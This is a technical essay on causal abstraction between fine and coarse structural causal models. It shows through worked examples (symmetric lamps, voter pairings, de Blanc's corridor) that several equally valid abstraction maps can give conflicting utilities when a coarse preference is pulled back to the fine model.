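# When several causal abstraction maps are valid and they disagree about value

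## Fine and coarse causal models, and how a utility passes between them

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that give each variable's value in terms of others, so one can work out the effects of changing something in the system. The same system can usually be described by many such models. For example, a model of a litre of gas can track some 10²² molecules or only temperature and pressure. Causal abstraction is the branch of causal modelling that studies when a coarse model counts as a correct summary of a fine one. It developed in the second half of the 2010s, and researchers now apply it to weather data, brains and neural networks. For neural networks, the fine model is the network itself and the coarse model is a guess at what the network computes.

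People mostly state what they want in coarse terms. Suppose a coarse model of a room contains a switch and a lamp, and someone assigns utility 1 to "the lamp is on" and 0 to "the lamp is off". A detailed model of the same room contains a switch that feeds two lamps, one on the desk and one on the shelf. While both lamps work, they light up together, so it doesn't matter which one counts as "the lamp". It does matter if one bulb is removed. If "the lamp" means the shelf lamp, the room with only the shelf lamp lit is worth 1 and the room with only the desk lamp lit is worth 0. If it means the desk lamp, these values are swapped. Each reading is a map from detailed states to coarse states, and both maps can pass the usual test for a correct causal summary. The stated utility then doesn't determine which of the two rooms is better.

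### Models, interventions and distributions

A structural causal model has endogenous and exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. Exogenous variables represent background conditions, and their values come from outside the model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, call an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables a context. In a given context, the equations determine the value of every endogenous variable, and these values together are a state of the model. A probability distribution over contexts therefore yields a distribution over states.

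An intervention changes a causal model's equations. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) defines a hard intervention as one that replaces the equations of some variables with constants and leaves the rest unchanged. A soft intervention puts in a new function instead of a constant. Removing a light bulb is a hard intervention, while increasing the weights of a neural network is a soft one, because the affected part still responds to its inputs. The founding definitions of abstraction cover only hard interventions.

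Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a small example of a model with several interventions. A room has two bulbs and a window. Each of the three independently provides light with probability 1/2, and the room is bright if at least one does. With no intervention, the room is bright with probability 7/8. Removing the first bulb lowers this to 3/4, and removing both lowers it to 1/2. The same model therefore produces a different distribution for each intervention. Nobody can reach the switch and there are no curtains, so the only possible interventions are removing one or both bulbs. Rubenstein and colleagues make this list of allowed interventions part of the model.

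### The exact-transformation condition

Take a fine model L and a coarse model H. An abstraction map, τ, sends each state of L to a state of H. An intervention map, ω, says which coarse intervention each allowed fine intervention counts as. Rubenstein and colleagues call H an exact transformation of L when

τ(P_L under i) = P_H under ω(i), for every allowed intervention i.

On the left, we intervene in the fine model, obtain a distribution over fine states, and apply τ to each state to get a distribution over coarse states. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then use the coarse model to predict the result. The map is exact if both routes always give the same distribution.

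ω must meet two further requirements. First, every allowed coarse intervention must have at least one fine counterpart, so that a person could actually carry out each action in the coarse model. Second, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention extends another by setting more variables, its coarse counterpart must extend or equal the other's coarse counterpart. Order preservation rules out a case constructed by Rubenstein and colleagues, in which two models satisfy the equation above even though the untouched fine system corresponds to a coarse system on which somebody has intervened.

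Whether τ is exact depends on which interventions are allowed, as the two bulbs show. Suppose the coarse model has one variable for "some bulb is working" and one for "the room is bright". Some bulb works with probability 3/4, and the room is bright if some bulb works or there is daylight. With no intervention, the fine and coarse models agree. They also agree if someone removes both bulbs, which counts as setting "some bulb is working" to false and leaves the room bright with probability 1/2 in either model. But if someone removes only the first bulb, the chance that some bulb works is 1/2 in the fine model. The coarse model cannot produce that number, since its bulb variable either follows its own equation (3/4) or is set to a constant. Fixing the brightness variable does not help, because brightness still varies in the fine model. So this τ is exact if the only allowed action is to remove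 both bulbs, but not if one may remove a single bulb.

Some maps that look natural fail the exactness condition. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and different experiments reached contradictory conclusions about its effect. Rubenstein and colleagues trace the trouble to the map that adds the two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, into one number. LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart. The map fails because the coarse intervention "raise total cholesterol" has no definite result. A preference over total cholesterol would therefore have been a preference over a variable that is no use for predicting heart disease.

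### What the condition lets through, and the stricter notions

The test is easier to pass than the cholesterol case suggests, because even unrelated models can pass it. Example 3.4 of Beckers and Halpern uses two such models, say one of the tides and one of a card game. Each model puts all its probability on a single context, so it is certain to be in one particular state, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. The map τ sends every state of the tide model to the one state that the card game is certain to be in. The translated tide distribution is then a point mass on that state, as is the card game's own distribution, so the condition holds. The same construction works in the other direction, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

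Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of stricter definitions. A *uniform transformation* must remain exact for every probability distribution over the fine contexts, meaning that for each one, some distribution over coarse contexts makes the equation true. They prove an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. There must be a second map, from fine contexts to coarse contexts, under which the two models match in every context and under every allowed intervention, not just on average.

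Uniformity rules out agreement that holds only for particular distributions. Suppose the fine model has one binary variable and the coarse model has two that always equal each other. Let τ send 0 to (0, 0) and 1 to (0, 1). If the fine variable is certain to be 0, the map is exact. But if 1 has any positive probability, τ can produce (0, 1), which the coarse model can't reach in any context, so the transformation isn't uniform.

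Beckers and Halpern also say that uniformity rules out Example 3.4, but this appears to be a slip for the map as they print it. A τ that sends every state to the same coarse state translates every tide distribution into the same point mass, and the card-game distribution that puts all its probability on the chosen context always matches it. Surjectivity, the requirement that τ reach every coarse state, does rule out the constant map, but they introduce it only in their next definition.

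That definition also handles two other cases that uniformity allows. In Example 3.10 both models have binary variables X₁ and X₂. In the first model X₂ copies X₁. In the second each variable depends only on its own background condition, so neither affects the other. The allowed interventions set X₁ to a value x in the first model and set both variables to x in the second. Let τ be the identity and let ω map "set X₁ to x" to "set both to x". Both interventions produce the state (x, x), and each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. The problem is that ω turns an intervention on one variable into an intervention on two, even though τ leaves the state unchanged.

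Beckers and Halpern therefore compute ω from τ instead of letting it be chosen freely. Given a fine intervention that sets some variables to certain values, they apply τ to every fine state with those values, including states the equations would never produce. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the fine intervention translates to setting those coarse variables to those values. At most one coarse intervention can match, and if none does, the fine intervention has no translation. In Example 3.10, the states with X₁ = 0 are (0, 0) and (0, 1). The identity map leaves them unchanged, and they are exactly the states with X₁ = 0 in the other model, so "set X₁ to 0" must translate as itself and the trick no longer works.

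Their Example 3.11 gives the coarse model an extra variable that acts as a master switch. When the switch is 1, the coarse model behaves like the fine one, and when it is 0, the coarse model can behave arbitrarily. A τ that always sets the switch to 1 passes the uniform test, even though the supposedly coarse model then contains behaviour with no counterpart in the fine model. Requiring τ to be surjective excludes this case too. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of the competing definitions, describes surjectivity on outcomes as usually a staple of abstraction, because it means that every coarse outcome has an explanation at the fine level. None of the definitions he reviews requires a one-to-one map between variables, since that would forbid merging them.

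A *τ-abstraction* combines these repairs. The map τ and the context map are both surjective, the models match in every context under every allowed intervention, and the allowed coarse interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed fine ones.

The modeller still chooses which fine interventions to allow, except in a *strong* τ-abstraction, where the models must match for every fine intervention that has a translation, and every possible coarse intervention must be the translation of some fine one. For example, suppose the fine model describes an object by its velocity v, height h and mass m, and the coarse model describes it by its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. If we fix only the mass, at some positive number, v and h can still be chosen to give any pair of energies, so the rule translates "fix the mass" as "do nothing". But changing the mass of a moving object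 changes its energy, so the abstraction is not strong. Beckers and Halpern suggest allowing only interventions that set all three quantities together, which gives an ordinary τ-abstraction. Other maps fail to be strong because some coarse interventions have no fine counterpart. If one coarse variable counts the black pixels in the upper half of a picture and another counts those in the left half, the two counts share a quarter of the pixels, so nobody can set one count while leaving the other completely free.

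The last notion in the series is *constructive* abstraction, in which the fine variables fall into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, plus a possibly empty remainder that the map ignores. Each coarse variable is a function only of its own group. The energy example doesn't fit this pattern, because mass enters both coarse variables, but Beckers and Halpern's voting example does. Ninety-nine voters fall into three blocs of thirty-three, the coarse model keeps only each bloc's total and the winner, and the allowed interventions are to run or not run either of two advertisements. Setting the votes of a whole bloc translates into a coarse intervention, but making voter 3 vote yes does not, because it leaves the bloc total free to be anything from 1 to 33, and no coarse intervention has that effect.

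Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, and they conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, perhaps given some minor technical conditions. John Wentworth doubted this conjecture in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. He withdrew his first counterexample, which related colliding particles to a fluid, and then offered a second. In it, a fine variable records how a list has been shuffled, and the coarse model contains the unshuffled list. Every coarse variable then depends on the record of the shuffle, so the groups of fine variables overlap. He didn't give a full proof, but the example is a reason not to assume that every valid map divides the fine variables into non-overlapping groups.

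Later authors have kept the grouping and sometimes relaxed the other requirements. The bulb map shows why that matters. It has the constructive shape, with two bulbs in one group and brightness in another. But removing one bulb leaves all coarse states possible, so the 2018 rule translates the removal as doing nothing, although it plainly lowers the chance of light. By that standard the bulb map is neither strong nor constructive. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define constructive abstraction so that the models need to agree only about interventions on whole groups. The bulb map satisfies that version because the coarse model predicts the light correctly however both bulbs are set. Lorenz and Tull also report that the field still has no unified formalism and no consensus on which notion suits which situation. The basic ingredients are fairly stable, though.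 *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) builds its maps from a grouping of the variables, a surjective map of values for each coarse variable, and a map between the background conditions.

Massidda and colleagues show that τ does not always determine ω once soft interventions are allowed. In their example, the fine model adds and multiplies integers, and the coarse model records only whether each integer is even. The background conditions never make the first two integers both odd. Suppose an intervention replaces the third variable with the sum of the first two. The sum is even when both have the same parity, so the coarse counterpart could be "true if the first two agree". It could also be "true if both are true", because the two rules differ only when both integers are odd. Massidda and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring agreement on all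 settings of the variables, including those that never occur. This settles which ω goes with a given τ, but does not address how many τ's there are.

### Carrying a utility down to the fine model

Let U be a utility on the coarse states. To evaluate a fine state x, translate it and look up the result:

(U∘τ)(x) = U(τ(x)).

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early source for the pulled-back utility and predates the work on exact transformations. De Blanc considers an agent whose utility U is defined on the states of one world model and who then adopts another. For example, someone trained in classical physics might have a goal about the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. He proposes finding a map φ from the new model to the old one and using the pulled-back utility U∘φ, which he tests on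 a corridor that turns out to be one square longer than the agent believed. The map can also send a new state to a probability distribution over old states, in which case the new state gets the average utility under that distribution. He also wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled.

Composition has a good property when τ is exact. Intervene in the fine model, and the expected value of U∘τ is the average of U over the translated distribution. Exactness makes this distribution the same as the one the coarse model predicts under ω(i). So

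expected U∘τ under i = expected U under ω(i).

An allowed action has the same expected utility at either level. In the bulb example, if utility is 1 when at least one bulb works and 0 otherwise, doing nothing has expected utility 3/4 and removing both bulbs has expected utility 0 in both models.

A pulled-back utility also assigns the same value to any fine states that τ merges, so the room with one working bulb is worth exactly as much as the room with two. In the extreme case, the constant map of Example 3.4 gives every fine state the same utility. A person who cared about the outcome of the card game and used this map to translate that concern to the tides would have to be indifferent between all tides. The stricter definitions matter for values because they rule out maps that are formally exact but carry no usable information about what is good.

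The definitions of causal abstraction do not always single out one map. They test whether a particular τ is valid, and several can pass. Beckers and Halpern, for example, call H a constructive abstraction of L if it is one "for some τ", which allows for more than one. For many scientific purposes this hardly matters, because one good map is enough to justify using the simpler model. But carrying a utility U from the coarse model to the fine one requires a particular map, because U∘τ depends on τ. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) has a small example with three clusters of fine variables and three binary coarse variables. Before considering the probabilities, there are six ways to pair the clusters with the coarse variables. The probabilities and causal relations may rule out some of these pairings, but the definitions don't guarantee that only one will remain.

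Rubenstein and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had provided no criterion for choosing among the possible exact transformations of a model. They also remarked that one can fix any two of the fine model, the coarse model and τ, and ask what the third must satisfy. If both models are fixed, more than one map τ may qualify. This happens most simply when a model has parts that one can swap without changing any causal relation.

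## Several exact maps from symmetries and relabellings

Suppose a lever on a control panel has four equally likely positions: far left, left, right and far right. These light a signal dark red, light red, light green and dark green respectively. A coarse model of the panel has two binary variables, X for the lever and Y for the signal. X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y copies X.

One exact map sets X = 0 for the two left positions and X = 1 for the two right positions, and sets Y = 0 for both reds and Y = 1 for both greens. Another exact map swaps the labels, so left and red are 1 and right and green are 0. If the stated utility is U = Y, a green signal is worth 1 and a red one 0 under the first map, and the reverse under the second. Both maps are even constructive in the 2018 sense of Beckers and Halpern. They group the variables the same way and merge the same fine states, and differ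 only in which label each merged state gets. The labels 0 and 1 play the same role in the coarse model.

### Automorphisms

An automorphism of a causal model is a relabelling that leaves the model as it was. It consists of a permutation σ of the model's states and a permutation ρ of its allowed interventions, which must satisfy

σ(P under j) = P under ρ(j), for every allowed intervention j.

In other words, carrying out j and then relabelling the resulting states gives the same distribution as carrying out the relabelled intervention. ρ must also preserve order in both directions, so that one intervention extends another exactly when their relabelled versions do. If doing nothing is an allowed intervention, ρ must map it to itself, because it is the only one that all the others extend. σ must then preserve the model's distribution when nobody intervenes.

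Swapping 0 and 1 in both variables is an automorphism of the coarse panel model. The table shows this for some of the interventions on X, Y or both, and the rest work the same way.

| Intervention | Resulting states (X, Y) | The same states after the swap | Intervention that produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (0,0) or (1,1), half each | (1,1) or (0,0), half each | Do nothing |
| Set X to 0 | (0,0) | (1,1) | Set X to 1 |
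| Set Y to 0 | (0,0) or (1,0), half each | (1,1) or (0,1), half each | Set Y to 1 |
| Set X to 0 and Y to 1 | (0,1) | (1,0) | Set X to 1 and Y to 0 |

If all these interventions are allowed, the full swap is the model's only automorphism besides the identity. To preserve the untouched distribution, σ must map the pair (0,0) and (1,1) to itself, so a σ other than the identity can exchange those two states, exchange (0,1) with (1,0), or do both, which is the full swap. Suppose σ only exchanges (0,1) with (1,0). Setting Y to 0 gives an even mixture of (0,0) and (1,0), which σ turns into an even mixture of (0,0) and (0,1), and no intervention in the model produces that mixture. Exchanging only (0,0) with (1,1) fails for the same reason.

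When fewer interventions are allowed, more permutations pass. If the only allowed intervention is doing nothing, all four permutations (the identity, the two partial exchanges and the full swap) pass. *Neural Causal Abstractions* gives a similar example with three binary fine variables. With only the empty intervention allowed, rearranging values of equal probability keeps the map exact, even if the new map has no causal interpretation. In one of the rearranged maps, the coarse version of a variable A takes its value from a different fine variable.

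### Composing a map with an automorphism

Let (τ, ω) be an exact map from L to H, and let (σ, ρ) be an automorphism of H. For every allowed fine intervention i,

σ(τ(P_L under i)) = σ(P_H under ω(i)) = P_H under ρ(ω(i)).

The first step uses the exactness of τ, and the second uses the definition of an automorphism. So σ∘τ, paired with ρ∘ω, also satisfies the exactness equation. The map ρ∘ω still reaches every allowed coarse intervention and preserves order, because ω and ρ both do.

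An automorphism (σ′, ρ′) of the fine model works in the same way, except that it acts before τ instead of after it:

τ(σ′(P_L under i)) = τ(P_L under ρ′(i)) = P_H under ω(ρ′(i)).

Both results are special cases of a lemma by Rubenstein and colleagues, which shows that the composition of two exact transformations is exact. An automorphism is an exact transformation from a model to itself. They also show that permuting the labels of variables is an exact transformation, and they call this a good sanity check, since it would be a problem if the labelling mattered. The labelling doesn't matter for prediction, but it does matter for a utility such as U = Y, because the utility refers to the labels.

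The difficulty remains under stricter definitions if they also allow composition. Beckers and Halpern prove that uniform transformations compose. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines abstraction using category theory, a branch of mathematics built around composable mappings, and composition follows directly from that definition.

If τ is surjective, there are at least as many exact maps as there are permutations of the coarse states that come from automorphisms of the coarse model. Suppose two automorphisms send some coarse state y to different places. Because τ is surjective, some fine state x has τ(x) = y, so composing τ with each automorphism gives two exact maps that disagree about x. The argument needs surjectivity because if τ sends everything to one coarse state, two automorphisms that differ only on the other states give the same map.

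In the voting example from the previous section, the three blocs respond differently to the advertisements. If they all responded in the same way, we could permute the three bloc totals without changing the coarse model, which gives at least 3! = 6 exact maps. A utility that depends only on who wins would be the same under all six, but one that depends on the first bloc's total would not. (A later section gives the general test for which utilities survive a symmetry.)

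Automorphisms of the fine model don't always produce new maps. If voters in the same bloc decide independently and with the same probabilities, we can exchange any two of them, but the bloc's total stays the same and so does τ. In the room with a desk lamp and a shelf lamp, however, exchanging the lamps turns the map under which "the lamp" means the shelf lamp into the one under which it means the desk lamp. The exchange produces a new map even if the coarse model, with its one switch and one lamp, has no symmetry.

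### Facts that break the symmetry

Suppose the lever is on the left 70% of the time and the coarse model gives X = 0 a probability of 0.7. The first map is still exact, but the swapped map fails because it gives X = 0 a probability of 0.3 when nobody intervenes. A base rate of 0.51 would also rule out the swapped map, but only by a small margin, so it could still pass if we accept maps that are only approximately valid.

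Base rates help only if the coarse model comes with probabilities and the validity test uses them. Beckers and Halpern's τ-abstractions need no probability distribution, and we can also swap 0 and 1 in their map between background conditions. So both panel maps would pass their test even if the lever were on the left 99% of the time.

An asymmetric mechanism can rule out the swap whatever the base rate is. If the signal shows the wrong colour 10% of the time whichever side the lever is on, the swap is still valid, because both settings fail equally often. But if the signal only goes wrong when the lever is on the right, setting X to 0 always gives Y = 0, while setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 only 90% of the time. The swap requires these two probabilities to be equal, so it fails here, and it fails the deterministic test too.

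Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) give an example of such a label swap in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*. Their fine model contains environmental stress, smoking and lung cancer, and their coarse model leaves out stress. In both models, a person made not to smoke avoids cancer with probability 0.88, and a person made to smoke avoids it with probability 0.38. The map α keeps the labels, while the map β swaps smoker with non-smoker and cancer with no cancer.

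β turns out not to be a second exact map. If we make someone a non-smoker in the fine model, they get cancer with probability 0.12, and β relabels this as a 0.12 chance of "no cancer". But β also translates the intervention as making the person smoke, for which the coarse model gives "no cancer" a probability of 0.38. Zennaro and colleagues measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. They report an abstraction error of 0.22 for β and 0 for α.

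The swap fails because smokers get cancer with probability 0.62, while non-smokers avoid it with probability 0.88. If both probabilities were 0.88, β would have an error of 0, even though 24% of people smoke in the fine model and 80% do in the coarse one. This is because the error measure compares only mechanisms, not base rates.

Zennaro and colleagues propose a second measure, information loss, which does take base rates into account. It compares the original fine distribution with the one reconstructed from the coarse model. β has a lower loss than α, 0.31 against 0.44. Swapping the labels turns the coarse model's 80% smokers into 20%, close to the fine model's 24%. But β also counts cancer as "no cancer". If someone assigned utility 1 to "no cancer" and chose the map by information loss alone, the pulled-back utility would favour getting cancer. So a measure that uses base rates can distinguish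 two maps and still rank the wrong one higher, for instance when the two models describe different populations.

### The corridor and its mirror image

De Blanc's corridor example shows how facts about an agent's body can rule out a symmetry. The agent first believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. Its sensor reports "left end", "right end" or "neither". Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

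De Blanc represents each model by matrices. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next square from each present square, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of the sensor readings. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Besides the map φ from new squares to old ones, he looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to stand in for the other:

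- T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ and T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹, for each action x;
- A₁ ≈ A₀φ and A₀ ≈ A₁φ⁻¹.

The first condition, for example, means that we can predict a step in the new corridor by translating the agent's position to the old corridor, taking the step there and translating back. To score a pair of maps, de Blanc adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the matching columns. This divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another, so a lower total is better. (In the printed formula the sensor terms have an extra matrix factor, which makes their dimensions disagree. The terms above follow his explanation in words.)

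De Blanc then searched for good maps by hill-climbing, starting from random values and making small improvements until none were left. The search found several local optima. In the best result from ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor map to the two ends of the old one, the second square maps to the second, and the fourth maps to the third. The middle square has no natural counterpart, and φ sends it to the old second square with probability 0.503 and the old third square with probability 0.496. The pulled-back utility is 1 at the right end of the new corridor and 0 everywhere else, which is what he thought it should be.

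This φ is a close match but not an exact map. Suppose we avoid the split by counting both the second and middle squares as the old second square. A step left from the middle square then leaves the agent in the old second square, but the old model predicts that it moves to the first.

Now consider the mirror image of φ, which sends the left end of the new corridor to the right end of the old one and reverses everything in between. Two facts count against it:

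- **The motor symbols have fixed meanings.** An agent at the new left end that steps left stays where it is. The mirror map places this agent at the old right end, where a step left would move it by one square. The prediction is wrong.
- **The sensor tells the two ends apart.** At the new left end the sensor reports "left end". The mirror map predicts "right end".

Either fact is enough to rule out the mirror map, so both must be removed to make it valid. First, suppose the sensor reports only "end" or "not an end". The sensor terms are then the same for φ and its mirror image. Second, suppose the criterion lets us choose which old action corresponds to each new one, just as ω matches interventions in a causal model. We can then pair the new "left" with the old "right". Reversing the old corridor turns every step left into a step right, so the movement terms for the mirror map now equal those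 for φ. The two maps get exactly the same score, but the pulled-back utility of the mirror map is 1 at the left end and 0 everywhere else. An agent that originally wanted to stand at the right end would therefore walk to the left end if it used the mirror map.

The mirror map scores the same as the original, so more runs of the search wouldn't settle which map to use. More runs can help with ordinary local optima, because one of these usually scores better than another.

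We can write the corridor, a state-transition model, as a causal model over time steps. Each time step has variables for the agent's position, action and sensor reading, and each position depends on the previous position and action. The allowed interventions set the actions. Reversing all the positions and swapping left and right in every action is an automorphism of the four-square model if the distribution of starting squares is also symmetric. If the agent replaced its model with another four-square corridor, both the identity and the mirror map would be exact.

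When the model is written this way, it has the symmetry even if the sensor distinguishes the two ends, because σ can also exchange the readings "left end" and "right end". So the sensor rules out the mirror map only because de Blanc doesn't let its readings be relabelled. He treats the agent's sensor and motor symbols as fixed properties of its body. He leaves open what to do when someone replaces the sensors or motors, in which case neither set of symbols could be assumed to stay fixed.

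### Relabelling the model as well as the map

There is more freedom when an algorithm learns the coarse model from data than when both models are given in advance, as they have been so far. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) studies models in which hidden factors affect the observed variables. It proves that one can relabel the values of each factor by any one-to-one function, adjusting the mechanisms to match, without changing how the observed variables behave with or without interventions. Asymmetric mechanisms don't rule out these relabellings, because the mechanisms change along with the labels. An algorithm that learned the smoking model could use 1 for smokers or for non-smokers, and either model would fit the data equally well. Someone who writes a utility for "the first factor equals 1" therefore has to find out what 1 means in the learned model.

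Relabelling the fine model is just as easy. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) note in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that any one-to-one change of the fine states preserves exactness if the equations and interventions change with it. However, a hard intervention may no longer be hard after the change. For example, if we replace the first of two binary variables with a new variable that is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they are equal, then setting the original first variable to 0 means copying the second variable into the new one, which is not a hard intervention. Relabelling gives a new description of the system and a new map to go with it. It gives two maps between the same two models only if the relabelled model is identical to the original, in which case the relabelling is an automorphism.

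Zaghw and colleagues also prove a partial converse to the composition result, for deterministic models and interventions on whole groups of variables. If two constructive maps use the same groups and merge the same fine states, they differ only by a relabelling of the coarse values. If both maps also lead to the same coarse model, the relabelling must be an automorphism of that model. Under these conditions, a coarse model with no symmetry allows only one exact map for each way of merging the fine states.

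There may be several ways to merge fine states. *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026) notes that several abstraction maps may fit the same fine and coarse distributions, and that summaries of causal models generally don't single out one solution without additional structure. The shelf-lamp and desk-lamp maps merge different fine states, and a symmetry of the fine model relates the two maps. Two maps can also use different groups of fine variables that no symmetry swaps.

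## Several exact maps from different groupings of variables

Beckers and Halpern group the ninety-nine voters in their example into three blocs because voters within a bloc respond to the advertisements in the same way. If all ninety-nine responded alike, any of the roughly 2 × 10⁴⁴ divisions into three blocs of thirty-three would give the same coarse model. Each division is a different map from votes to bloc totals, so a utility that depends on the totals can change with the division.

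### Four voters in two pairs

An example with four voters shows the problem. Each voter independently votes yes (1) with the same probability p, and otherwise votes no (0). The value of p depends on which advertisements run. The coarse model keeps the advertisements and two totals, G₁ and G₂, each counting the yes votes in one of two pairs of voters. The only allowed interventions are running or withholding an advertisement.

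The voters can be paired in three ways: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. Any pair's total is 0 with probability (1 − p)², 1 with probability 2p(1 − p) and 2 with probability p². The two totals are independent because no voter belongs to both pairs. So the three maps give the same distribution over coarse states for every choice of advertisements, and if one is exact, all three are.

Suppose someone dislikes division between the two groups and states the utility U = −|G₁ − G₂|. The best value is 0, when both groups cast the same number of yes votes. The worst is −2, when both members of one group vote yes and both members of the other vote no.

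| Votes of voters 1 to 4 | Pairs 12 and 34 | Pairs 13 and 24 | Pairs 14 and 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) or (0,0,1,1) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1,0) or (0,1,0,1) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (1,0,0,1) or (0,1,1,0) | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| One yes vote, or three | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All yes, or all no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under 12|34, the vote (1,1,0,0) scores −2 and (1,0,1,0) scores 0. Under 13|24, the two votes swap scores. The two maps differ on four of the sixteen possible votes, which together have probability 4p²(1 − p)², or 1/4 when p = 1/2. They still give every advertising campaign the same expected utility, as the next section explains.

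This is an example of the fine-model symmetry from the previous section. Swapping voters 2 and 3 turns the grouping 12|34 into 13|24, and the swap is an automorphism of the fine model as long as people can only intervene on the advertisements. If the two groups are households, only one pairing is intended, but neither causal model contains information about who lives with whom.

### Interventions on the voters themselves

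Only some experiments on the voters could help. Making voter 3 alone vote yes has no coarse counterpart under any of the three pairings, just as it has none under the blocs of thirty-three, so allowing this experiment would make all three maps fail. Beckers and Halpern call it critical that their example excludes interventions on individual voters.

Making voters 1 and 2 both vote yes is more informative. Under 12|34, this intervention sets G₁ to 2. Under either of the other pairings, each pair has one certain yes vote and one undecided voter, so again no coarse intervention matches. If this intervention is allowed, only 12|34 remains exact.

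But we have to fix the list of allowed interventions before we choose the map. Under the 2018 definition of strong abstraction, the allowed interventions are whichever ones τ can translate. The map for 12|34 can translate interventions that set voters 1 and 2 together, and the map for 13|24 can translate interventions that set voters 1 and 3 together. Each pairing therefore satisfies the definition with its own list, and all three maps are constructive in the 2018 sense. The definition helps us choose a pairing only if we already know which voters someone can act on together.

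Several maps can be exact even when the voters differ. Suppose voters 1 and 2 usually vote yes and voters 3 and 4 usually vote no. If the coarse model has one supportive group and one sceptical group, only 12|34 fits its probabilities. But if it has two mixed groups, each with one supporter and one sceptic, then 13|24 and 14|23 both fit, and they disagree about (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,1). If we ignore probabilities, and each voter's background condition could make them respond to the advertisements in any way, then every pairing passes the τ-abstraction test, including pairings of very different people.

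Using a version of the example with 100 voters, Englberger and Dhami propose instead to group people by how the advertisements affect them, even if their initial opinions differ. Their condition is that once we know how many people in a group voted yes, the advertisements give no further information about which of them did.

For two voters who decide independently, this means that an advertisement must multiply both voters' odds of voting yes by the same factor. Suppose it raises one voter's odds from 4:1 to 8:1 and the other's from 1:4 to 1:2. If exactly one of them votes yes, the odds that it was the first voter are 16:1 with or without the advertisement. Englberger and Dhami could put these two voters in the same group, while the original example would separate them because their probabilities of voting yes differ. Someone who cares about "the first group's votes" would therefore care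 about different people's votes depending on which rule formed the groups.

### Two lamps with different switches

Suppose a house has a kitchen lamp with an on–off switch and a hall lamp whose switch has three settings: off, low and high. The fine model records the setting of each switch and whether each lamp is lit. Each switch is off half the time, and the hall switch is on low a quarter of the time and on high a quarter of the time. The coarse model has one switch and one lamp. The switch is on half the time, and the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on, unless someone intervenes.

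The kitchen map takes both coarse variables from the kitchen and ignores the hall. The hall map takes both from the hall, ignores the kitchen, and counts both low and high as "on". Both maps are exact and constructive. Turning the hall switch counts as doing nothing under the kitchen map, which is correct because nothing in the kitchen changes. The same holds if someone forces a lamp on or off directly. Unlike in the voting example, both maps stay exact even if we allow every hard intervention on every variable.

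If U is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise, the two maps disagree whenever exactly one lamp is lit, as the desk-lamp and shelf-lamp maps did. If the two switches are independent, the maps disagree half the time.

No symmetry relates these two maps, because they group the fine states into sets of different sizes. The fine model has 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 states, including those that occur only after an intervention. The kitchen map sends six of them to each of the four coarse states. The hall map sends four to each coarse state in which the switch is off and eight to each in which it is on. Relabelling the fine or coarse states cannot change these sizes, so it cannot turn one map into the other. Checking both models for automorphisms would therefore miss this kind of disagreement.

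*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes three operations for simplifying a causal model. Marginalisation removes variables and links their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge combines several variables into one, and value merge treats several values of a variable as the same. The kitchen map needs only marginalisation, to remove the hall. The hall map uses marginalisation to remove the kitchen, then value merge to combine "low" and "high".

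Each map discards half the house, but requiring every fine variable to belong to some group would not exclude either map. For the kitchen map, we can put both switches in one group and both lamps in another, then compute the coarse switch from the kitchen switch alone and the coarse lamp from the kitchen lamp alone. Every variable then belongs to a group, but τ is the same function as before. A rule that excluded the kitchen map would have to require each coarse variable to depend on every member of its group. That would also exclude many useful summaries, since ignoring irrelevant detail is a large part of what abstraction is for.

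### Where a cause ends and its effect begins

Two groupings can also differ in where they divide a single causal chain. In a doorbell, for example, a button controls an electric current and the current rings a bell. All three variables are binary, and the current and the bell each copy the variable before them. The button is pressed half the time. The coarse model has a cause X and an effect Y that copies it.

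One map groups the button with the current, and takes X from the current and Y from the bell. The other groups the current with the bell, and takes X from the button and Y from the current. Suppose the allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting any one of the three variables. Both maps then satisfy the exactness condition of Rubenstein and colleagues, but they translate some of the interventions differently:

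| Intervention on the doorbell | Y is the bell | Y is the current |
|---|---|---|
| Set the button | Set X | Set X |
| Set the current | Set X | Set Y |
| Set the bell | Set Y | Do nothing |

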